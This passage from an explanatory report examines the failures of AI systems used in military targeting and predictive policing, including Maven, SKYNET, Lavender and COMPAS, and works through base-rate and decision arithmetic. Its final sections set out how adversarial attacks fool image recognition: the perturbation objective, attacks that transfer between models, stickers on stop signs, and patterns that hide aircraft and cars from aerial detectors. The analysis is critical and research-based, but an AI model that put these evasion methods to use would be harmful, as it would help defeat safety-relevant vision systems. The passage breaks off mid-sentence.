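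These are changes in P(x), the mix of inputs, because the training pictures mostly showed people against sand. The missing turrets also make the label "tank" ambiguous. An analyst looking for tanks that can still fight would not want wrecks, so someone has to decide whether the label includes them before anyone can measure accuracy.

### The Air Force target recogniser

The results of a US Air Force experiment include the system's confidence in its own answers, a figure that is missing for Maven. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the experiment in remarks reported by the news site Defense One in December 2021. The software had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at a slant by one sensor. The Air Force then gave it images of several missiles, taken from almost directly overhead by another sensor. The software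 was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed at once. The published account does not separate the effects of these changes or give the number of images. A missile seen from above has a different outline and casts a different shadow, so the change of angle alone could have caused much of the drop in performance.

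An invented example shows why the confidence mattered. Suppose striking the wrong object does 30 points of harm and leaving a real missile alone does 20. To minimize expected harm, a commander should strike only if the probability of a real missile exceeds 30/(30 + 20), or 0.6. A second look with another sensor does 4 points of harm and always shows whether the missile is real.

The software makes 100 detections, of which 25 are correct. If it reports a confidence of 0.9 for each, the expected loss from a strike seems to be 0.1 × 30, or 3 points, which is less than the 4 points for a second look. The commander strikes all 100, and the actual loss is 75 × 30, or 2,250 points. If the software instead reports 0.25, the expected loss is 22.5 points for striking and 5 for holding back, so the commander takes a second look at all 100, for a loss of 400 points. The detections are equally inaccurate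 in both cases, but the lower confidence leads the commander to check them.

False confidence changes the decision only when the threshold for striking lies between 0.25 and 0.9. In that range, a commander who believes the 0.9 will strike when the true probability of 0.25 calls for restraint. If a missed missile were more than three times as harmful as a mistaken strike, the threshold would be below 0.25, and the rule would recommend striking at either probability unless a second look were available. If a mistaken strike were more than nine times as harmful as a miss, the threshold would exceed 0.9, and the rule would recommend holding back at either probability.

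### A public test with satellite images

*WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of datasets for measuring the effects of distribution shift, which researchers can use to study the same problem openly. Its satellite-image task uses pictures from Functional Map of the World, a dataset developed with money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence services. The model has to classify each picture as one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. The task does not involve vehicles, but anyone can download the pictures, repeat the test and see exactly what changed.

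Koh and colleagues train the model on about 77,000 images taken before 2013 and use about 22,000 taken from 2016 onwards for the main test. Between the two periods, new buildings go up, and land use and the available imagery change. They also divide the results among five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) and report accuracy in the worst one, because a model can have good average accuracy and still fail throughout one region, especially if few of the pictures come from there.

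Their standard model, an image-recognition network with ordinary training, gave roughly these results:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Same years as training | 60% | 58% |
| 2016 onwards | 53% | 32% |

Average accuracy fell by 7 percentage points in the later years, but accuracy in the worst region fell by 26. The worst region in those years was Africa, which supplied few of the training images. On images from the training years, accuracy in the worst region was almost as high as the average, so a developer who tested only on those images would have had no warning of the drop. A single figure for Maven, such as 60%, could hide a similar spread.

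Koh and colleagues also tried several training methods designed to cope with distribution shift, but none beat ordinary training on this task. Larger models have done better. In *Model Soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP, a network OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. They adapted copies of it to the satellite task with different settings, then averaged the copies' parameters. Average accuracy on the later images rose to about 70%, and accuracy in the worst region rose to about 48%.

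That is a large improvement on 32%. Training on hundreds of millions of general pictures made the model more accurate everywhere, but the gap between the average and the worst region hardly changed, going from about 21 points to about 22. Armies can start from such networks too, and Maven's founders planned from the beginning to adapt commercial technology to military data. The WILDS results suggest that armies would still need to test accuracy separately in each theatre of war.

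### Why military training images are scarce

An army can have hundreds of thousands of hours of video but too few useful images to train a recognition algorithm. Training a single algorithm may take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and most of the footage shows nothing of interest. A new missile launcher may be rare and kept under a roof most of the time, so there are few chances to photograph it. Enemies also hide or disguise equipment to prevent recognition.

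Existing images are held at different levels of classification, and Shultz and Clarke call the lack of a system that can move data quickly between those levels the greatest roadblock to military AI. Sometimes the data isn't kept at all. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when Maven's developers wanted to build software for finding submarines, they learned that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy resisted before providing the data, which the team supplemented with hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, buoys, port cameras and infrared systems.

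Each new sensor also makes older pictures less useful. A tank that fills much of a drone's frame may cover a few dozen pixels in a satellite picture, and radar images look nothing like photographs. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that at an automated passport gate a traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture, while the object NGA wants to identify fills about 0.02% of a picture from space.

The labels may be wrong. Labellers usually work from the same kind of picture as the software, without inspecting the vehicles on the ground. If they made mistakes as often as the soldiers in the 2024 figures, about one tank label in six would be incorrect, and the software would learn some of those mistakes. Careful labelling by several people should produce fewer errors, but it is slower and costs more. In November 2025, NGA awarded a contract for labelling Maven's data worth up to $708 million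 over seven years.

### Rapid retraining and synthetic images

Retraining on pictures from the new theatre is the most direct remedy. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, Manson said that Maven's models had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. US forces gathered more satellite images, asked technology companies for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The team eventually narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen.

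By May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets it had found with Maven's help. Kraus reports 70 on some days and a record of 267. The effort clearly made the system more useful, but these counts include only locations that people chose to pass on, so they do not measure the share of detections that were correct. Nobody has published accuracy from before and after the retraining. The ten false detections per square kilometre and the 30% in snow suggest much of the problem remained.

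The software can be retrained on images of enemy vehicles in the field only after those images have been collected, so it is likely to perform worst in the first days of a war. The Russian column outside Kyiv in 2022 was relatively easy to detect because it had many similar vehicles on an open road. Training a model on images of it would help less with detecting single tanks under trees.

Developers can generate synthetic images from computer models of vehicles and landscapes before a war begins. The labels are correct because the software that draws a tank also records where it is. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer et al., 2020) tested this approach on aircraft. The project involved In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, and combined satellite pictures of 14,700 real aircraft with 50,000 synthetic pictures. Models trained only on synthetic pictures did clearly worse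 on real ones. Adding a small share of the real pictures to the training data closed most of the gap.

Better results are possible without real training images. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), Inkawhich and colleagues trained software entirely on simulated radar images of military vehicles and tested it on real ones. Ordinary training worked less well because the simulated images differed from the real ones in ways people might not notice. The researchers reached more than 95% accuracy by varying the images, changing the training method and combining several models.

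That experiment was far easier than a battlefield search. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built the dataset by simulating the same ten vehicles that appeared in the real images, in matching positions, and each image showed one vehicle for the software to identify. In a war, the software must first find the vehicle among buildings, trees and wrecks, and the vehicle may be a type that nobody has modelled.

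Simulated images cover only the conditions that their designers think of. Designers can easily add snow to a scene, but the images will include tanks without turrets only if someone thinks to remove the turrets. An army that trains its software mostly on synthetic images therefore still needs real, labelled images from the new theatre to measure how often the software is wrong.

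## Scoring people as likely offenders or militants

Courts and police forces use prediction systems to estimate who will commit a crime, and intelligence agencies have used similar methods to estimate who belongs to an armed group. Software can learn to recognize a tank by its shape in pictures, but future violence and secret allegiance have no such outward sign, so these systems infer them from past arrests, phone records or travel. Militants are a tiny share of the population, so most alarms can be false, as with alarms for rare gearbox failures.

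### Risk scores in criminal courts

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant or prisoner will reoffend. Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), sells it to US courts and prison services, which use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on such tools and notes that Equivant discloses little about how COMPAS works, but that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. Most risk tools in use are this simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

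Typical inputs are age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. The tool is meant to predict a new offence, but researchers can't observe offences directly, so studies of COMPAS and competing tools usually count rearrests or new convictions. They therefore miss a burglar who is never caught, and may count someone arrested by mistake as having reoffended.

One systematic review covered six tools for pretrial decisions, including COMPAS. Their AUC, a measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, compared with an average of 0.65 for the original version of the Epic sepsis model. For tools used in sentencing, AUCs in the larger studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Very few studies report calibration, so a judge usually can't tell whether a stated risk of 30% is accurate.

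Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have predictive power, but that the evidence is too weak to show which is best or how any of them would perform outside the places where researchers tested it. The tools seem to have little effect on decisions. In the first randomised field trial, judges who saw recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time but made about as many errors as judges who did not see them.

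### Police forecasts of people and places

Chicago's police kept a list of people whom software rated as most likely to be involved in gun violence, as victims or perpetrators. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated an early version in 2016. People on the list were no less likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting, but the police were more likely to arrest them for one. The software may have identified future gunmen. Officers may also have used the list to find suspects, in which case the list helped cause the arrests that seemed to confirm its predictions.

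Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold forecasts of where crimes would happen rather than who would commit them. In 2023 the news outlet The Markup compared the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes people later reported to the police, and found that very few of the forecasts matched a reported crime.

A low match rate partly reflects how rare crimes are. Suppose a burglary occurs on one in 2,000 police shifts on an average block, and the software picks blocks with ten times the usual risk. Only one forecast in 200 would come true, even though the software had usefully identified riskier blocks. A fairer test would compare its forecasts with a plain map of past burglaries. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, doubt the value of forecasts that change in real time, because the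 areas are so small and recorded crimes so few. They think police can identify lasting hotspots of violence by combining their own records with those of hospitals and ambulances. They also cite the Chicago study among evaluations that found no evidence that forecasting tools prevent crime.

In a workshop, 30 police officers, community representatives and academics in Britain rated uses of AI. All four groups that discussed individual risk profiling called it unacceptable, and they objected more to the idea itself than to how well it worked. All three groups that discussed hotspot maps would allow them with rigorous checks. Most participants were already involved in efforts to reduce racial bias in policing, so the result does not show what the public or the police in general think.

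### The SKYNET slides

SKYNET was a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of leaked slides, dated June 2012, about a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The NSA knew a handful of couriers and wanted to find others who used their phones similarly. It searched about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, seen in Pakistan, and one person may have several.

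The software worked from metadata, such as the time of a call and the mast that carried it, and reduced each phone's history to 80 measurements. A second set of slides published by The Intercept lists behaviour that interested analysts, including travelling regularly between particular cities, only receiving calls, frequently changing SIM card or handset, and often switching the phone off.

The NSA's researchers tested the software on seven known couriers. They left out one courier at a time, trained the software on the other six and checked whether it could pick out the seventh's phone from 100,000 random phones, whose owners they assumed to be innocent. A simple method, which compared each phone with the average courier's, flagged 20% of the random phones when set to find half of the couriers. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, flagged only 0.18% when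 set to find the same share.

The researchers then added more examples by taking phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, according to a clearer copy of the slides from The Intercept. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%, while the system again missed half of the couriers. But the couriers' average ranking got slightly worse, and the closing slide shows the new false-alarm rate with the better ranking from the earlier version.

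These rates are much less certain than they look. Seven couriers, like a handful of gearbox failures, are too few to give a reliable detection rate. A rate of 0.008% among 100,000 phones is only eight phones, and chance could have made that four or 15. Patrick Ball, a data scientist, told SC Magazine that random forests were a good method, but that the NSA had too little training data, the data were unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate.

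When the researchers scored all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring ones were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had selected them for surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have included about 0.64 tasked phones on average. The software was therefore much better than chance at finding phones that interested analysts. This does not show that it was as good at finding couriers, because analysts monitor many people on suspicion alone.

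The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he has "absolutely" denied, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who meets militants may travel and use a phone much as a courier does.

Nobody outside the US government knows whether SKYNET contributed to drone strikes. According to *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, published on the law site Just Security, the programme probably did not choose targets alone, and it is more likely that people weighed metadata alongside other sources. The NSA's slides include a step in which a person evaluates the travel reports. The arithmetic below therefore describes the software's output, not the number of people killed.

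### Precision when targets are rare

Suppose a system scores N people, of whom a share b are real targets. It flags a share s of the targets and a share f of everyone else. The flagged group then contains s × b × N targets and f × (1 − b) × N innocent people. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability that a target sets off an alarm into the probability that an alarm is about a target, and the two can be very different.

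This example assumes that SKYNET's 55 million phones belong to 55 million people, 100 of whom are couriers. The NSA's slides give no estimate of the number of couriers. If the software finds half of the couriers and has a false-alarm rate of 0.008%, it flags 50 couriers and about 4,400 innocent people. Its precision is 50/4,450, or about 1.1%, so about 99% of the people it flags are innocent, even though it clears 99.992% of innocent people.

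The result depends heavily on the assumed number of couriers:

| Assumed couriers | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.008% false alarms | Precision at 0.18% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 53% | 4.8% |

At the higher rate, the software would flag about 99,000 innocent people, a figure that Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives. At the lower rate, half of the alarms would be correct only if Pakistan had about 8,800 couriers.

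Searching a smaller group can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If other intelligence showed that all 100 couriers were among 55,000 people, the same error rates would give 50 correct alarms and about four false ones. But the error rates would probably be higher in such a group, because people who live and travel near militants resemble couriers more than other people do. The NSA had this problem with its first detector, which did much worse when the researchers tested it only on phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

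Courts have a far higher base rate. In the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the main outcomes, such as a new arrest, occurred in close to 30% of cases. A tool with modest accuracy can still be right about many of the people it flags when reoffending is this common.

Bayes' rule also limits how fair a court's tool can be. Suppose a tool flags 60% of future reoffenders and 20% of other people, whatever group they belong to. Its flags are correct 75% of the time in a group where half reoffend, but only 56% of the time in a group where 30% do. The tool's error rates are equal in both groups, yet a flagged person in the first group is more likely to reoffend. Adjusting the tool so that its flags are correct equally often in both groups would make the error rates unequal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that research prompted by the controversy over COMPAS established this conflict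 between definitions of fairness.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people in Gaza to kill. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts +972 also shared with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The officers described software that processed large amounts of data to find men with the characteristics of Hamas or Islamic Jihad militants. According to Democracy Now!, Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The military has not disclosed all of the system's inputs or how the system combined them.

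The report put Lavender's error rate at 10%, a figure The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats. Officers said the military approved the system for wide use after checking a sample of its output and finding 90% of it correct. This check probably compared the software's labels with other intelligence available to analysts, which may have contained some of the same mistakes.

Lavender's 10% error rate is the share of listed people who did not belong on the list, so its precision would be 90%. SKYNET's 0.008% is the share of all innocent people whom the software flagged. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender listed 3,700 people by mistake, or about 0.17% of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million residents. Its false-alarm rate would then be about 20 times SKYNET's. Its precision would still be far higher than in the example with 100 couriers, because militants are a much larger share of Gaza's population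 than the couriers are of the population in that example.

A precision of 90% is still low for a decision to kill. Under the decision rule from the opening section, it justifies a strike only if mistakenly killing someone is less than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive. Abraham also reported that the military often struck listed men at home with their families, so even a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill many civilians, whose deaths the rule leaves out.

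The Israeli military (IDF) disputes both the description of the software and the account of how people used it. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Its response, also quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), rejected "outright" the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. A military spokesman added that the database was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found that distinction unclear because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members would in effect list potential targets.

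The dispute over human review is about how long officers spend on each target. An extract from Abraham's report in Longreads (2024) describes officers who did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. This check might reveal that a phone had passed to a wife or sister, but it would not identify a man whom the software had listed by mistake. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

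The military replies that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be true, since the officers describe what they did rather than what the rules required. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected could show whether they followed the directives, but the military does not appear to have published any. Its denial that the software predicts anything is harder to reconcile with the officers' accounts.

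### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded fact that stands in for what the user wants to know. In COMPAS, arrests stand in for crimes, and in SKYNET, the word "courier" in a report stood in for being a courier.

Errors in a proxy matter most when they affect some groups more than others. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, but the police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The recorded reoffending rates would be 15% and 7.5%. Software trained on these records would rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and it would appear accurate when tested against the same records. Jorgensen and colleagues note that the chance of the police learning of a crime varies with race, sex and age.

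The error can also grow. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes police who pay extra attention to an immigrant neighbourhood with average crime. They record more crime there than elsewhere, and software that learns from their records will recommend more patrols there.

Some labels record only officials' earlier decisions. In the 1980s a British medical school trained a program on its past admissions, and the program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people from immigrant backgrounds. Counting "tasked" phones as successes carries a similar risk, because a system can score well by matching the analysts' assumptions about who is suspicious.

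Just Security points out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make a person a lawful target, so even a correct label may not justify an attack. For someone who is not a fighter, the legal test is whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities, which depends mainly on what he does. Similarly, the Lieber Institute at West Point notes that facial recognition can identify a man but cannot establish whether he is a civilian or whether he is a fighter who has surrendered.

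### Few confirmed cases and lost outcomes

US courts handle many thousands of defendants a year and record what happens to them, whereas the NSA had only seven confirmed couriers as examples. Adding labels from intelligence reports made the training set larger but less reliable. Keeping only phones with suspicious travel made the new examples resemble what the software was already designed to detect.

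A system also needs confirmed examples of innocent people. The NSA assumed that random phones belonged to innocent people. If Pakistan had 100 couriers, this mattered little, since a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none. With 10,000 couriers, the sample would contain about 18, and some of the eight "false" alarms might have been correct. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the Gospel, an Israeli military system that recommends buildings and other sites to bomb, had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected.

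Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. When a judge jails a defendant, no one learns whether the defendant would have reoffended if released, so the data on reoffending cover only people whom judges considered safe enough to release. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Jailed defendants might have behaved differently from released ones with the same record, because the judge may have seen something in court, such as a gang tattoo, that the data do not include.

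Courts offer a partial way around this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, used bail cases that a court had assigned to judges at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would jail, so researchers can observe how those defendants behave. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions. They estimated that following their algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates come from simulations that use the observed behavior of released defendants.

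After an air strike, the people killed can no longer be observed to check whether the predictions about them were right, and investigators may be unable to reach the site or identify the dead. According to Just Security, US records classed the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". If an army labelled such people militants and trained its software on those labels, it would reinforce the software's predictions even where they were wrong. An agency that watches suspects before acting can gather more evidence about them and learn how often its alarms are false.

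### The chance to appeal

A defendant knows that the state has accused him, has a lawyer, and can dispute the facts behind a risk score and appeal against the sentence. The maker of COMPAS keeps much of its method secret, which makes its scores harder to challenge than they should be, but a defendant can still show that the court has his age or criminal record wrong. A successful appeal also corrects the record that later systems learn from.

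A person whom an intelligence agency has marked as a militant usually doesn't know it, so he can't point out that he is a journalist or that his brother now uses his phone. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporter who believed that his government was trying to kill him in Syria, sued. According to SPYSCAPE, the judge dismissed the case after the government argued that it would expose state secrets. His former lawyer thinks the lawsuit still stopped the attempts on his life, but nobody can verify this.

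Detainees in war fall between these two positions. International law requires states to review periodically whether certain detainees still need to be held, and the United States set up such reviews in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo. Detainees have some opportunity to respond in these reviews, but officials may rely on intelligence the detainees are not allowed to see.

### Should militaries learn from criminal justice?

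*Predicting Enemies*, a 2018 law article by Ashley Deeks, argued that armed forces would soon adopt algorithms like those used by courts and police, and should learn from the problems these had caused. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State fighters do not reliably identify themselves, so an army has to work out who belongs to the group, much as police do with gangs. US forces detained at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq and had to judge how dangerous they were. In 2006 the military was already using an algorithm to predict where Iraqi insurgents would place roadside bombs, similar to Geolitica's crime forecasts.

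Critics of civilian systems had objected to biased data, secrecy and excessive trust in the software's advice. Deeks expected these objections to be stronger in war, because outsiders can already barely oversee military operations, and algorithms that are hard to explain make oversight even harder. She called this combination a "double black box". She proposed that the military state how, when and why it uses predictive algorithms, and under which laws. She believed this would improve both its decisions and public support.

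The main objection to carrying methods over between criminal justice and war is that their laws and purposes differ too much. A criminal court punishes a person for an offence the prosecution has proved. Detention in war is supposed to prevent a future threat, and an attack on a fighter requires no conviction. The rule for cases of doubt is also less settled in war. The treaty Additional Protocol I requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the 2016 version of the US military's law manual rejected a legal presumption of that kind and called for commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had.

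Deeks accepted much of this in a later post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog. She warned of a "portability trap", a term from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors for the harm that can follow when people reuse software in a social setting it wasn't designed for. American developers understand American crime data fairly well, and a conviction requires significant evidence. Labels such as "threat" and "non-threat" in a foreign war seldom receive such scrutiny.

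In the same series, Lorna McGregor stressed that the law of detention varies even between kinds of armed conflict, and that both human rights law and the law of war require a decision about each individual. An algorithm instead applies a correlation found in data about other people. She and her co-authors consider detention by algorithm alone unlawful. She adds that human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer can understand and reject the result.

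Deeks answered that a more reliable forecast may be worth using even if it rests on statistics, that it may support release, and that judges also draw on their memories of similar defendants. Her reply is stronger for detention than for killing. A review board can hear the detainee, and if it releases him, the army may later learn whether he returned to the fighting. She also assumes that testing has shown the algorithm to be more reliable, which is hard to show with seven known couriers.

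McGregor wants militaries to use civilian experience as a starting point and then reassess the risks for each kind of conflict. On that view, an army could adopt the courts' methods of testing, such as checking calibration and comparing errors between groups, without adopting their labels or thresholds. It would also have to decide how many false positives it is willing to accept, a question Deeks puts directly to militaries.

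## Objects altered to fool image recognition

An army operating under enemy drones knows that software may be searching the drones' pictures for its vehicles, so it can try to evade detection by changing how they look. People whom an intelligence agency scores as likely militants are less able to adapt, because they seldom know which habits the software looks for. In experiments, researchers have fooled image recognition with stickers on road signs and printed patterns on car roofs. Russia has laid car tyres on its bombers, apparently also to fool image recognition, although the evidence for this is mainly an American official's explanation.

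### How a small change causes a large error

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the picture to increase it. Let x be the picture, y its correct label, f the model and δ the change to the picture. The attacker looks for the δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the loss, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest change the attacker will accept, perhaps because people would notice a bigger one. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, and minimises the loss against that answer instead.

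Small changes to each pixel can be enough to fool a model because a picture has many pixels. Consider a simple model that, like the original Epic sepsis model, converts a weighted sum of its inputs, z, into a probability. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and z is 1, so the model gives a 73% probability that the picture shows a tank. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, darkening those with positive weights and brightening the others. Each change lowers z by 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to −1, and the probability of a tank falls to 27%.

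Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving z by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail on an altered picture that looks as clean as the original to a person. Modern image recognition models are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often respond to very small changes in roughly the same way.

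Someone who alters a real object has less freedom than someone who edits a digital image. The person altering the object usually cannot change the background, cameras do not register very faint changes, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. The view also changes as the camera moves. Physical attacks therefore tend to use a bold pattern on a small area, and researchers look for a pattern that works on average across many views.

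### Why attacks carry over between models

An attacker needs the model's parameters to find the most damaging change exactly. An attacker without them can train a substitute model on similar pictures, find a change that fools it, and try that change on the target model. If the change fools the target too, the attack has transferred.

A RAND Corporation study for the US military, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, examined attacks meant to hide objects. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much secrecy protects a model. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of small pictures in ten categories, and it reached 73% accuracy. They then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge:

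| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Model design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Complete secrecy raised accuracy under attack by only 10 percentage points. Blurring the pictures used to train the attacker's substitute model, to imitate a different camera, raised accuracy under attack to 20%. The experiment used one small model and digitally edited pictures, so the figures are a poor guide to any military system.

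The usual explanation for why an attack on one model can also fool another is that models trained on similar pictures learn similar regularities. Raff, Benaroch and Farris note in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) that many of these regularities are correlations that improve accuracy but are brittle. For example, a texture that often appears alongside tanks helps a model find them, even though it is not part of what makes something a tank. If two models rely on that texture, a pattern that disrupts it can mislead both.

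Adversarial patterns transfer less dependably between detectors, which have to find objects in a larger scene as well as label them. In a review of earlier work, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, describe patterns made for the detector YOLOv2 that worked poorly against its successor, YOLOv3. However, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, report that patterns placed around a target transferred well between several aerial detectors. An attacker who does not know which detector the enemy uses therefore has a reasonable chance of success but cannot count on it.

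### Stickers on road signs

In the best-known physical experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues built two road-sign classifiers (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). One was trained on 17 types of American sign and was 91% accurate in tests. The other was trained mostly on German signs and was 95.7% accurate. The researchers had full access to both, and tried to make each one label a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

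The researchers tested three altered versions of a stop sign. One was a full-size poster of the sign with subtle changes across its surface. The other two used black and white stickers on a real sign, arranged to look like graffiti in one version and abstract art in the other. For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each version from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. They also filmed the signs with a smartphone from a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles an hour, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

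| Alteration | Classifier | Success, standing | Success, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American signs | 67% | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

An attack counted as a success only if the classifier labelled the stop sign as the chosen speed limit, so a label of "yield" counted as a failure. The classifier for American signs recognised the unaltered sign every time, and the one trained mostly on German signs correctly labelled 99.4% of the researchers' own 181 stop-sign pictures.

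The stickers did not become less effective with distance within the range of the standing tests. The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, all within 10 feet of the sign. Angle mattered more for the classifier trained on German signs. The stickers failed to fool it in three photographs, all taken from the side, while every head-on photograph produced the wrong speed limit. The researchers did not test rain, snow or fog, and they let the lighting vary without measuring its effect.

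Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it, but a car's software would have to do this itself. When they varied the crop, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The stickers produced some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, and any wrong label could be just as dangerous at a junction.

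Detectors, which have to find the sign in the image themselves, were harder to fool. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites tests in which the leading detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues say that an improved version of their method later fooled a detector. Neither result involved a self-driving car that had to decide whether to brake. The experiments support the claim that stickers can fool a sign classifier whose parameters the attacker knows. A policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center went further than this evidence, warning that a few pieces of tape could turn a stop sign into a green light "in the eyes of a self-driving car".

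### Printed patterns seen from the air

Armies have long hidden equipment under nets, but a net large enough for an aircraft is awkward to use and may leave a recognisable outline. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, worked with the Dutch defence ministry and three universities on an alternative. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes their attempt to hide aircraft from YOLOv2 with a small coloured pattern.

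The researchers digitally pasted the patterns into aerial and satellite pictures. Because covering part of an aircraft with anything makes it harder to detect, they compared each pattern with random noise of the same size. They measured average precision, a score that combines the share of aircraft found with the share of detections that are correct. They treated the detector's results on the unaltered pictures as the correct answers, so those results scored 100%.

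| Pattern | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52% | 6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94% | 38% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99% | 83% |

The large pattern covered 4% of the box around the aircraft, and the small one covered 1%. A less colourful version, which people would find harder to spot, worked much less well. The researchers rotated the patterns through every angle, because aircraft can face any way in an aerial picture, but they did not test distance or weather. They expected a printed pattern to have a similar effect but had not tried one.

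Du and colleagues did print their patterns. They trained YOLOv3 to find cars from above and used their full knowledge of it to design two kinds of pattern. One was a poster of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof. The other consisted of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car. The researchers filmed cars in a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They measured how far each pattern reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present. For stationary cars in sunlight, the reductions were:

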